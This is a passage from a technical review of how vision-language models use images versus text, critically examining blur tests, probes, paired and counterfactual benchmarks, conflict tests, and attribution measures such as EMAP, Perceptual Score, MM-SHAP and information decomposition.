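Models tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same questions. Zhang ranked the questions by sensitivity for each model, and the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. It was highest on POPE, at 0.55. Zhang takes this as evidence that insensitivity depends on the question rather than the model. The result only partly supports that, because a correlation of 0.40 leaves room for large differences between models. The models could also agree because some objects are easy to recognise despite the blur, or because a question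 is about something that isn't in the picture, so their agreement doesn't show that they ignore the same pictures.

### A probe that detects blur

Zhang tested whether the visual information was lost before it reached the language model, using the 83 questions that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a probe to detect from the vision encoder's output whether a picture was blurred. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, yet the blur changed the models' most likely next token on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the blur but the language model often fails to use that information.

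The probe doesn't show that anything relevant to the answer was lost. A person can notice that the dog in a photograph is blurred, still see that it is a dog, and correctly give the same answer. To show that a model ignored a relevant change, a probe would have to detect that the dog was no longer recognisable while the model still answered yes.

Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy to get a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that had learned nothing would still be right half the time, so the gap would be about 0.39 to 0.48 even if the encoder kept no trace of the blur. Zhang also chose these questions because the blur had little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions where it had a larger effect, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time. The blur may have done less damage to the pictures in the questions Zhang chose.

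Most of the insensitive answers were also correct. Low sensitivity was associated with more errors on POPE, where Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of questions wrong in the least sensitive fifth and none in the most sensitive. The relation was reversed on MMVP, with 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

The best candidates for real failures are questions that a model answers wrongly and with high confidence, and for which blurring the image has no effect. Zhang found 11 questions that met these criteria for three models at once, including some in which the models denied that clearly visible objects were present. These cases are a very small part of the 40% to 97%.

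### Tracking the answer inside a model

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, from June 2026, tests more directly whether a model has the relevant information but doesn't use it. The researchers used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the right answer, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones.

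They then trained a probe for each layer of the language model, the successive steps in which it processes its input. These probes estimated the count itself rather than whether the picture had been altered. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 62.5%.

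Compared with the blur probes, this is much better evidence that a model can represent the right answer and still give another one. The shares may be somewhat too high, because a case qualified if the true leg count passed 50% at any one of several layers, and the probes' estimates varied a lot between layers. In the remaining cases, the model may never have counted the legs correctly.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether changing the model's internal state would change its answer. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the ordinary picture, but at one layer they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with the state from the edited picture, and measured how far the answer shifted towards the edited count. Replacing the state had little effect in the early and middle layers. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, almost entirely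 in the attention step, where the model draws information from other tokens.

The researchers conclude that visual evidence affects the answer only late in processing. The experiment shows that the late states matter, but it doesn't rule out a role for the earlier layers. The replacement changed the state at only one position and left all the visual tokens from the ordinary picture in place. If the model takes the count from those tokens at layer 27, a replacement before that point will have little effect, no matter how much the earlier layers contributed to the count. Even at the last layer, where the replacement reproduces the full effect of the edited picture, it multiplied the odds of the edited count by only about 1.35 on average. The researchers also ran the interventions on only this one model.

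The same study tests twelve benchmarks with increasingly blurred images. An answer counts as unchanged only if it stays the same at all seven levels of blur, the strongest of which makes outlines unrecognisable. On average, 29% to 48% of answers were unchanged, depending on the model. For POPE with the corrected labels, about half were unchanged, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers take this as a sign that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

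On POPE, a default answer could explain the result. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, the same score a model would get by always answering no. If the models answered no more often as the picture became unreadable, the unchanged answers would mostly be those that were already no. The models could still have reached those answers by looking carefully at the original picture. Repeating the test at seven blur levels rules out chance matches between random guesses, but it doesn't rule out a constant default answer.

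### Looking for signs of a mirage

*Mirage Probes*, also from June 2026, looks for internal signs of mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA rather than POPE. It labels an answer as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model, without the image, says that it can't answer or is unsure.

They also reworded each question four times to find versions with different labels, so that a probe couldn't rely on the topic alone. Probes that used one layer's main internal state from the run with the image were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 67% for a text-only classifier. This suggests that the model's internal state carries some signal beyond the wording, though often not much.

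Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, reached 97% on VQA-RAD. But the researchers based the labels on what the model wrote without the image, and the internal states covered that response. The probe may therefore have learned mainly to recognise when the model had said it couldn't answer.

The researchers hypothesize two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms a false internal picture and answers as if that picture were real. Their main evidence is that the labels were easier to predict on VQA-RAD, where the questions give few clues to the answer, than on the other benchmarks. However, the benchmarks differ in many other ways that could explain this difference.

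The labels are also unreliable for questions that either input can answer. A model that reads a scan carefully still gets the mirage label if it gives the same answer, in similar words, from the patient's history alone.

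## Paired images, reworded questions and conflicting inputs

When researchers blur part of a picture, the correct answer usually stays the same, so a model may be right to give the same answer as before. Other tests change an input so that the correct answer changes too. A model that ignores that input will get at least one version wrong.

### Scoring by pair

Suppose researchers ask each of 100 yes-or-no questions about two photographs, and the correct answer is always yes for one and no for the other. That makes 200 items. A model that isn't shown the photographs and always answers yes is right on 100 of them, so it scores 50% by item. Under paired scoring, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for both photographs. The model that always answers yes then scores 0%, because it gets one photograph in every pair wrong. A model that guesses at random also averages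 50% by item, but it gets both photographs right only a quarter of the time on average, so it averages 25% by pair.

| What the model does | By item | By pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the photographs for 40 questions, answers yes for the rest | 70% | 40% |
| Reads the photographs for 40 questions, tosses a coin for the rest | 70% | 55% |

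The models in the last two rows read the photographs equally often, but their pair scores differ by 15 points because they choose answers differently when they can't read them. A pair score well under 25% therefore suggests that a model repeats its answers, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the photographs.

VQA v2 already contained pairs like these, and later researchers built smaller and harder sets. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 346 charts, maps, optical illusions and other images, and people edited 181 of them to change the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each of the 455 questions appears in about two and a half versions on average, for example with the original image, an edited one or none. A question counts as correct only if the model gets every version right.

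GPT-4V, the best model tested, answered 67.58% of the items correctly but got every version right for only 31.42% of the questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.12% of the items correctly, about the same as random answers (45.96%). It got every version right for 9.45% of the questions, well below the 15.60% for random answers. Its share of yes answers was 27 points too high, so its answers often did not change when they should have. These models date from 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

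### Changing the picture and the question

*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question to each pair of photographs. Suppose one photograph shows a man sitting and a woman standing, and the other shows the reverse. The questions are "Is the man sitting?" and "Is the woman sitting?" The answers are yes and no for the first photograph, and no and yes for the second. As in the lamp pattern from the discussion of information theory, neither the photograph nor the question alone gives any information about the answer, so the items are synergistic by design.

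The benchmark's makers looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, had confused with each other. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and two people checked each answer. This produced 7,600 items in English. A model can earn credit for correctly answering a single item, one question on both photographs, both questions on one photograph, or all four combinations of question and photograph.

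| | Single item | Both photographs | Both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 12.7% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

The newest models in these results date from 2025. The best of them scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o on the strictest measure, so current models may well do even better.

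The scores also show how often a model's answer stayed the same when the photograph changed. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that was right for only one photograph must have given the same answer to both, assuming it always chose one of the two. GPT-4o got both photographs right for 64.4% of the questions. Its score by item was 17.2 points higher because it earned half a mark for each question on which it got only one photograph right. It therefore gave the same answer to both photographs on about 34% of the questions, and was wrong on both for only about 1%. The share of repeated answers was about 25% for o3 and 59% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

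GPT-4o's repeated answers are better explained by models favouring certain answers than by it ignoring the photographs on a third of the questions. By the same calculation, it also repeated its answer about 30% of the time when asked two questions about one photograph, and nobody would conclude from this that it had ignored the questions. The benchmark's makers found that many models lean towards "yes" on yes-or-no questions and towards "B" on multiple-choice ones.

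They also looked at the probabilities behind the answers. For each question, they moved the cut-off between the two answers until the model gave a different one for each photograph. GPT-4o then got both photographs right for 94.0% of the questions, up from 65.0% with the usual cut-off. Part of this gain arises because forcing the answers to differ raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. Even so, the photographs moved GPT-4o's probabilities in the right direction on nearly every question. The shift was often too small to change the answer, so a repeated answer is weak evidence that a model ignored a picture.

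Models A and B differ only on questions that can be answered from the text alone, so they could get identical scores on *NaturalBench*, which has no such questions. To tell the models apart, researchers need a question that seems to have an obvious answer, paired with a picture in which that answer is wrong.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

A counterfactual image shows something that contradicts what is normally true. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests with altered pictures of animals, logos, flags and other familiar things. In one test, the researchers added a third leg to pictures of birds and a fifth leg to pictures of mammals, then asked five models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that models answer mostly from memorised knowledge instead of inspecting the legs.

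In June 2026, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* reported much the same result from its counting test, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on only 3% of the edited pictures. Because Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a small model from 2025, the result shows that the effect is easy to reproduce but doesn't show that the newest models still have it.

Such pictures also test whether a model can see something rare. The models did even worse on birds (1.01%) than on mammals, which the 2025 researchers thought might be because birds' thin legs are harder to detect. The typical wrong answer doesn't show whether a model used the picture, since a model that ignores it will say that a bird has two legs, and so will one that processes it but misses the third leg.

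A model could even detect the third leg and still reasonably answer two. Suppose one bird picture in 10,000 shows three legs, and the visual evidence the model extracts from this picture is 100 times more likely if there are three legs than if there are two. The odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of two. The model has used the picture, and two is a sensible answer given such weak evidence. A person looking at three clearly visible legs has much stronger evidence and could not justify answering two in this way.

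Some evidence suggests that poor perception is only part of the explanation. In the June 2026 study, probes often recovered the true number of legs from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal representations even when the model answered with the usual number, so it had taken in at least some of the relevant information. Models also often reported the missing object in POPE pictures where Lan and colleagues had replaced it with another, even though rarity is less of a problem in those pictures.

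A more direct check would be to draw an invented creature with the same number of legs. If a model can count three legs on the creature but not on a bird drawn in the same style, its knowledge of birds is the likely cause of the error. If it fails on both, the pictures are too hard for it.

### Ruling out other causes

Guan and colleagues tried to sort errors by cause. If a model answers correctly for the original picture and repeats that answer for the edited one, they attribute the error to its prior knowledge. They classified 21.86% of GPT-4V's failures this way and 46.17% as misreadings of the picture, and counted the rest as mixed or uncertain. The first figure probably includes some misreadings, because a model that overlooks an edit also repeats its answer.

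In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) check for other causes of a model's errors before attributing them to the language prior. One picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. At each stage, a model judges one true and one false statement, and it passes only if it gets both right.

| Stage | What the model gets | Statements (true / false) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An ordinary picture of the statue and an instruction to use common sense | It holds a torch / it holds a sword |
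| Perception | The picture with the sword | The statue is there / an umbrella is there |
| Willingness to contradict common sense | The same picture, with a sentence about the sword | It holds a sword / it holds a torch |
| Language prior | The same picture without the sentence | It holds a sword / it holds a torch |

The third check matters because a model may fail to endorse an odd statement even when the prompt states it explicitly, which would be a fault unrelated to ignoring pictures. The next table gives the final-stage results for all items, and then for only the items on which the model passed every check.

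| Model | All items | After passing the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 66.4% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 46.7% | 58.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 34.1% | 68.1% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 21.0% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 20.9% | 42.0% |

MiniCPM-V-2 fails about two-thirds of the items, but only about a third of those for which it has the necessary knowledge and skills. Without the checks for that knowledge and those skills, a researcher would have blamed the language prior for many failures that had other causes. The checks also show a difference between InstructBLIP 7B and LLaVA-1.5 13B, which look equally bad without them.

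However, each model's figure in the last column covers only the situations on which that model passed the knowledge and willingness checks, so the models are compared on different questions. For the weaker models, the figures rest on a small part of the benchmark. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed the checks on only 74 of the 302 situations, and InstructBLIP 7B on 50.

The perception check is also too easy, because it tests whether a model can tell the Statue of Liberty from an umbrella but not whether it can make out what is in the statue's hand. A model could pass it, then mistake the sword for a torch and appear to be relying on its prior. Asking whether there is a sword in the picture, without mentioning the statue, would be a better check. Some properties, such as weight, are also hard to show in a picture. GPT-4o passed the final stage on every item about location but on only 61.0% of those about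 weight.

Lee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family relied less on the prior. InstructBLIP's score rose from 14.6% to 57.8% when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* reports that larger models lose slightly less accuracy when the image is missing. Both findings can be true, because a larger language model knows more answers that it can give without a picture and may also be better at following a picture that contradicts them.

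### Changing only the question

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* keeps the images the same and changes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images. One is a harder version of the original question, and two combine several smaller questions about the image. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so its wording is not based on the original question.

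All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%. The researchers also tested six open models without the images. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Question written from the image, with image | Question written from the image, no image |
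|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

Removing the image lowered the six models' accuracy by 34 to 61 points on the original questions, but by only 7 to 38 points on the questions written from the image. The drop was smaller on the questions written from the image because the models answered few of them correctly even with the image, so they had little accuracy to lose. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that these questions need the image less.

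The researchers treat the lower scores on the new questions as a first sign that the questions resist shortcuts in the text, though they call this evidence only suggestive. Judging by their own blind scores, shortcuts explain little of the drop in the open models. Phi-4 could answer only 5.2% of the original questions without the image, so losing clues in the wording can't account for much of its 40-point fall. The scores probably fell because the new questions are harder. Claude rated the original questions about 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty on average, and those written from the image 4.07. Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of Gemini's own answers to the questions it wrote from the image alone, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds.

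The researchers also added the smaller questions and their answers to the prompt. This raised accuracy on the questions built from them by about 18 points, which suggests that many failures came from not finding or combining details in the picture. But the added answers gave some of those details as text, so the gain doesn't show that the models read the picture any better.

Changing the question can still reveal shortcuts that removing the picture can't, such as a model answering "tennis" whenever it sees a racket and the words "what sport". To measure dependence on wording alone, though, researchers would have to rephrase each question without changing its meaning or difficulty, and none of the four kinds of new question does that.

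### When the inputs contradict each other

In a conflict test, each input supports a different answer, and researchers record which input the model's answer matches. Piao and colleagues built one such test, Tri-PvP, from 2,000 combinations of a picture, a sound and a sentence. One item might have a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a sheep. The question is open-ended and avoids words such as "see" and "hear", which might favour one of the inputs.

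They suspected that earlier tests had confused the type of input with whether it shows or states something, because pictures usually show things while text states them. They therefore made four versions of each combination, for a total of 8,000 items. The picture is either a photograph or a written statement on a white background, and the sound is either a real recording or a spoken statement.

The picture was the most common source of the answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version, often accounting for more than 60% of answers. Sound was usually the least common of the three sources. But the results depended heavily on the form of the evidence. When the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the picture 49.7% of the time if the picture was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a written statement. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound 0.9% of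 the time if the sound was a recording and 25.4% if it was speech.

The order of the inputs could matter just as much. When both the picture and the sound were statements, Gemma 4 followed the picture 75.9% of the time if it came first and 17.4% if it came in the middle. In the main results, the picture always came first. Averaged over all six orders, Gemma 4 still followed the picture more often than any other input, at 46.5%. The main finding therefore holds for that model, but testing a single order gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

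These results can be consistent with the view of Zheng and colleagues, who cite VLind-Bench among their evidence that models rely too much on language. In Tri-PvP, the picture conflicts with one sentence in the prompt, whereas in VLind-Bench it conflicts with what the model learned about the world from a huge amount of text. A model could easily follow a photograph over a caption and still report that a three-legged bird has two legs.

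Following the text can be reasonable when it conflicts with the image. The photograph may be blurry, and its caption may come from the person who took it. In one item from Guan and colleagues, a map of the United States has Delaware and Arizona swapped, and GPT-4V still placed Delaware farthest north, as it had without the map. This is an error only if the question is about the map, since the answer is sensible for the country itself.

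Piao and colleagues designed their items so that no input is more reliable than another. They count a response as right if it points out the conflict, lists all three inputs or declines to choose. That is reasonable for their test, although some of the conflicts aren't real contradictions. If a photograph shows a dog, the statement "A cat is involved here" can still be true. Outside the test, sources differ in reliability, and a model should take that into account. Researchers could test whether a model does so by telling it that a caption is unreliable and checking whether it follows the caption less often. Piao and colleagues leave such cues to future work.

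A more basic limit of conflict tests is that a model can follow one input without ignoring the others. Suppose a photograph favours "dog" by 20 to 1 and a sentence favours "cat" by 5 to 1. A model that combines the two has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "dog", and a model that ignores the sentence has odds of 20 to 1. Both answer "dog", as they would if the sentence agreed with the photograph. A conflict test would classify both as following the photograph, even though the first model uses both inputs on every item.

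Researchers could tell the two models apart by varying the strength of the evidence. If they blur the photograph until it favours "dog" by only 2 to 1, the model that combines the inputs switches to "cat", while the other still answers "dog". A test with only clear photographs and plain statements can't show this difference.

An experiment by Piao and colleagues suggests that a model can respond differently to conflicting inputs without getting better at using its inputs together. They adjusted how Gemma 4 chooses its words, favouring those that the sound supported and penalising those that the model would have chosen from all three inputs. When the picture and the sound were both statements, the share of answers that followed the picture fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, and the share that took no side rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. On OmniBench, an ordinary test of understanding pictures, sound and text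 together, the model's accuracy went from 38.4% to 37.4%.

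## Numerical measures of how much each input contributes

Conflict tests show which input a model follows, but not how much the other inputs influenced its answer. Several numerical measures estimate that influence. Researchers calculate them by running the model with inputs removed, swapped or masked, so redundancy in the benchmark affects the results much as it affects a simple removal test.

### Taking away the benefit of combining inputs

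A model can use an image and a question without combining them. It might simply add up evidence from each, so that a photograph of a tennis court always raises the score for "tennis" by the same amount, whatever the question is. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such a model additive. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), finds the additive model whose scores are closest to those of the model under test. It has four steps:

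1. Run the model on every question with every image in the test set, including pairs that don't belong together, and record the score it gives to each possible answer.
2. For each question, average these scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average them over all the questions.
4. For each original pair, add the question's average and the image's average, then subtract the average of all the scores.

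The last step subtracts the overall average because the other two averages both include it. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm correctly subtracts.) If accuracy falls when the new scores replace the old ones, the model was combining the inputs to get some of its answers.

The lamp questions from the discussion of information theory are a simple example. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" these scores, where a positive number means yes:

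| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | 1 | −1 |
| Is the lamp off? | −1 | 1 |

Both rows and both columns average zero, and so does the whole table. EMAP therefore turns all four scores into zero, and the model can no longer answer. Another model might have these scores:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | −1 |

The rows average 2 and 0, the columns also average 2 and 0, and the overall average is 1. The new top-left score is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, the same as before. The other three scores don't change either, because this model was already additive.

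Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT on VQA v2 and GQA, two datasets whose makers balanced them so that questions would require both inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | LXMERT | After EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

These large drops are good evidence that LXMERT combined the question with the image. The remaining accuracy was close to that of text-only models on the same datasets (44.3% and 41.1%), so much of it probably came from language priors.

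The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or predicting which of two Reddit posts was more popular. For each task, Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to the best model they had that could combine inputs. This lowered the score by 2.4 points on a task about how a tweet's text and image relate. On the other six, the score fell by at most 0.2 points or rose slightly.

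On one of the sentiment tasks, the best model scored 80.9% and a simple additive model scored 76.1%. The EMAP version of the best model still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage of almost 5 points came from making better use of each input separately. A researcher who saw only the first two scores might have attributed that advantage to combining the inputs.

A small loss under EMAP doesn't mean that a model ignored one input, since an additive model can use both. It doesn't even mean that the task can be done with one. Suppose the right answer is yes only if a photograph shows a dog and its caption also mentions one. With a score of 1 for yes and −1 for no, EMAP changes the table like this:

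| | Dog in photograph | No dog in photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in caption | 1 → 0.5 | −1 → −0.5 |
| No dog in caption | −1 → −0.5 | −1 → −1.5 |

All four scores keep their sign, so accuracy stays at 100%, even though a photograph of a dog is not enough to determine the answer. Hessel and Lee point out that when each input has a single yes-or-no feature, additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except the lamp pattern and its opposite. Additive models do much worse on more complicated rules. With three features per input, they could not perfectly reproduce any of more than 5 million random rules.

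Redundancy makes small losses harder to interpret. Models A and B both answer 400 text-sufficient items correctly, A from the text and B from the image. Most of the images that EMAP pairs with the sidewalk question don't show a sidewalk, so B would fall back on the text and answer grey, as A does. The question's average would then favour grey for both models. EMAP would probably leave both with the right answer, and the result would not show that B had used the original photograph.

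EMAP is also awkward to use with current models. A test set of 500 items requires 250,000 runs, and the model has to score the same list of answers every time. Multiple-choice letters can't serve as that list because option B means something different in each question. An image's average score for "B" across unrelated questions contains almost no useful information. EMAP would therefore reduce the model to something close to a text-only one, even on questions that the image alone could answer.

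### A separate score for each input

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, measure reliance on one input by swapping it at random between test items. For images, the score is

P = (accuracy with the right images − accuracy with shuffled images) ÷ Z.

Z makes scores comparable. It is either the model's normal accuracy or the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The score for questions works the same way.

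LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 69.0% to 36.5% with shuffled images and to 27.4% with shuffled questions. Dividing each drop by the original accuracy gives a score of 47% for the image and 60% for the question. The image score was 72% on "other" questions but only 24% on yes-or-no questions, and Gat and colleagues concluded that models mostly ignore the images for those.

The conclusion that LXMERT ignored the images on yes-or-no questions is too strong, because a wrong image can't lower accuracy as far when there are only two likely answers. With wrong images, LXMERT's accuracy on these questions fell from 85.3% to 64.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 49.5%, so LXMERT lost 58% of its advantage over that baseline. Shuffling the questions instead lowered its accuracy to 63.8%, so the same reasoning would imply that LXMERT ignored the questions too.

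The score was much more informative for CSS, the debiasing method with the highest accuracy on VQA-CP in Gat and colleagues' comparison. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. CSS adds training examples with important objects or words masked, which also changes the proportions of yes and no answers in training. To test whether the new proportions were enough to explain its success, they trained an older method, the stronger version of Learned-Mixin, on the CSS examples but left the images and questions unaltered. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%. This agrees with the criticism that methods could do well on VQA-CP by shifting their answers towards those common in the test set.

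Shuffling also exposed a shortcut in SocialIQ, where models judge whether a statement about a video of a social situation is correct. Shuffling the videos lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Correct statements tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative, and an off-the-shelf sentiment program that received only the statements was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the dataset's original model, which received all the inputs.

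The main objection to the Perceptual Score is that it depends on the dataset as well as the model. Gat and colleagues themselves note that the score will be close to zero if any single input is enough for the task. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) also showed in *SHAPE* that the score partly measures how strongly the inputs are correlated in the dataset. A replacement image from an item with the same answer tends to support that answer, while one from an item with a different answer tends to undermine it. The score averages these two effects, so Hu and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

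Hu and colleagues propose another score for how much the inputs work together:

C = accuracy with both − accuracy with the image only − accuracy with the text only + accuracy with neither.

For a perfect model on the lamp questions, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If each input gives the answer to a yes-or-no question by itself, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The score separates these two cases, but it would be 0 both for a benchmark with equal numbers of each and for one where the text gives every answer and the image gives none. The three information measurements have the same weakness.

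All of these scores use accuracy, which misses some reliance on an input. If a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, removing the image can't lower its accuracy on that item, even though the image caused the error. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, therefore measure changes in the model's output, whether or not it is correct. They hide many different combinations of words and image patches. For each word or patch, they estimate how much the output changes on average when it is added to a combination. This average is called a Shapley value, φ, and comes from a method for dividing a reward fairly among the members of a team. The text's share is then

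T = Σ|φ| over words ÷ (Σ|φ| over words + Σ|φ| over patches).

On VALSE, which tests whether models can tell a correct caption from one with an altered phrase, the text's share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. These results are evidence against the idea that all vision-language models of that time relied more on text than on images.

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared three measures for LXMERT on VQA v2, and present their own as the more balanced result. Putting the measures on the same scale shows that they don't disagree by much:

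| Measure | Image | Text | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy after deleting the input | 41.5 | 64.5 | 61% |
| Perceptual Score, before dividing by Z | 32.5 | 41.6 | 56% |
| MM-SHAP | 48.5 | 51.5 | 52% |

MM-SHAP can barely change even when performance changes a great deal. In one of VALSE's counting tests, the altered captions contain small numbers, which a biased model may be more likely to choose. LXMERT chose the correct caption 42.6% of the time on that test and 69.2% of the time on another counting test, but the text's share of the contribution was similar, at 46.4% and 47.3% respectively. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength because they want to measure use of an input separately from success, but it also means that MM-SHAP can't show whether a model used the image well.

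A balanced share can't distinguish redundancy from synergy either. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the whole image as one part and the whole question as another. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 when both are hidden and 1 when both are visible. The image's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the question:

- **Redundant item:** the image raises the probability by 0.5 alone and by 0 when the question is already visible, so its value is 0.25.
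- **Synergistic item:** the image raises the probability by 0 alone and by 0.5 when the question is already visible, so its value is also 0.25.

The question's value is also 0.25, so the text's share is 50% in both cases. Yet the model needs both inputs on the synergistic item, while either one is enough on the redundant item. Dividing the inputs into words and patches changes the numbers but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

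### Estimating redundancy and synergy from a model's answers

Information decomposition is meant to separate redundancy from synergy. To apply it to 26 models, Xiu and colleagues ran each model three times on every question: once normally, once with random noise replacing the image tokens, and once with noise replacing the question tokens. The noise had the same average and spread as real tokens. They recorded the probabilities the model gave each answer option. If the options' combined score was below a set threshold, they treated the model as having no preference. A small neural network then estimated the four parts of the information, using the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues.

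They found a large share of synergy in the adversarial version of POPE and in MMBench, which asks general questions about images. Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which asks medical questions, had less synergy and more information unique to the text. The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and drop in accuracy without images |
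|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

InternVL and Qwen models tended to have more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian models tended to have more text-unique information. On MMBench and POPE, the larger model had a higher share of synergy in nine of ten comparisons between models of the same family, although some of the differences were tiny. This is some evidence against the common expectation that larger models rely more on language.

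Xiu and colleagues treat the last column of the table as a check on their estimates, but the check is weak because synergy and the drop in accuracy both come from comparing a model's behaviour with and without the image. Without the image, an ideal reader loses the information U_v + S. They found that U_v was consistently small, so one would expect synergy to correlate with the drop in accuracy.

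POPE's high synergy follows largely from its design. The yes and no answers are balanced for every photograph, so the photograph alone gives no information about the correct answer. This means that R + U_v = 0, and both terms must be zero. The object's name doesn't determine the answer either, since the same object is present in some photographs and absent from others. Nearly all the information about the correct answers has to come from combining the photograph with the name, so any model that does well on POPE will show a lot of synergy.

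The researchers also report noticeable redundancy on POPE, and suggest that the object's name and the photograph can each confirm that the object is there. But the name can't give the correct answer, because the word "laptop" doesn't show whether a particular photograph contains one. The redundancy must come from patterns in the models' own answers or from errors in the estimate.

A model can have high synergy on POPE without checking whether the named object is in the photograph. Suppose it says yes whenever the object fits the scene. For a photograph of a desk, it would say yes to a laptop and no to a zebra, and for a savannah it would do the reverse. Its answer can't be predicted from the name or the photograph alone, so its synergy is high. But it would often still say yes after researchers had removed the object, and it could have a low Visual Sensitivity Index.

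Three limits apply to all of these estimates:

- **Noise in place of an input:** as with other replacements, a model's answers may reflect a default response to strange input.
- **Answers in place of correct labels:** the decomposition describes what determines a model's answers, whether or not they are right. A model that got every POPE question wrong by reversing a perfect model's answers would have just as much synergy.
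- **Correlation only:** the results don't show that increasing a model's synergy would make it more accurate. Some of the correlation may even come from answer formats. Xiu and colleagues mark an answer as wrong unless it begins with the right letter, so a model that doesn't answer with letters will score badly. It may also fall below their threshold, which would lower its estimated synergy.

A more basic limit is that the decomposition doesn't show which of two redundant inputs a model used, although it can separate redundant from synergistic information in the model's behaviour. When the researchers changed how they summarised the input tokens, most of the estimates they checked stayed identical to three decimal places, which suggests that the estimates depend almost entirely on the answer probabilities. If models A and B give the same probabilities in all three runs, they will therefore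 get practically the same estimates, even though only B reads the image when the text is enough.

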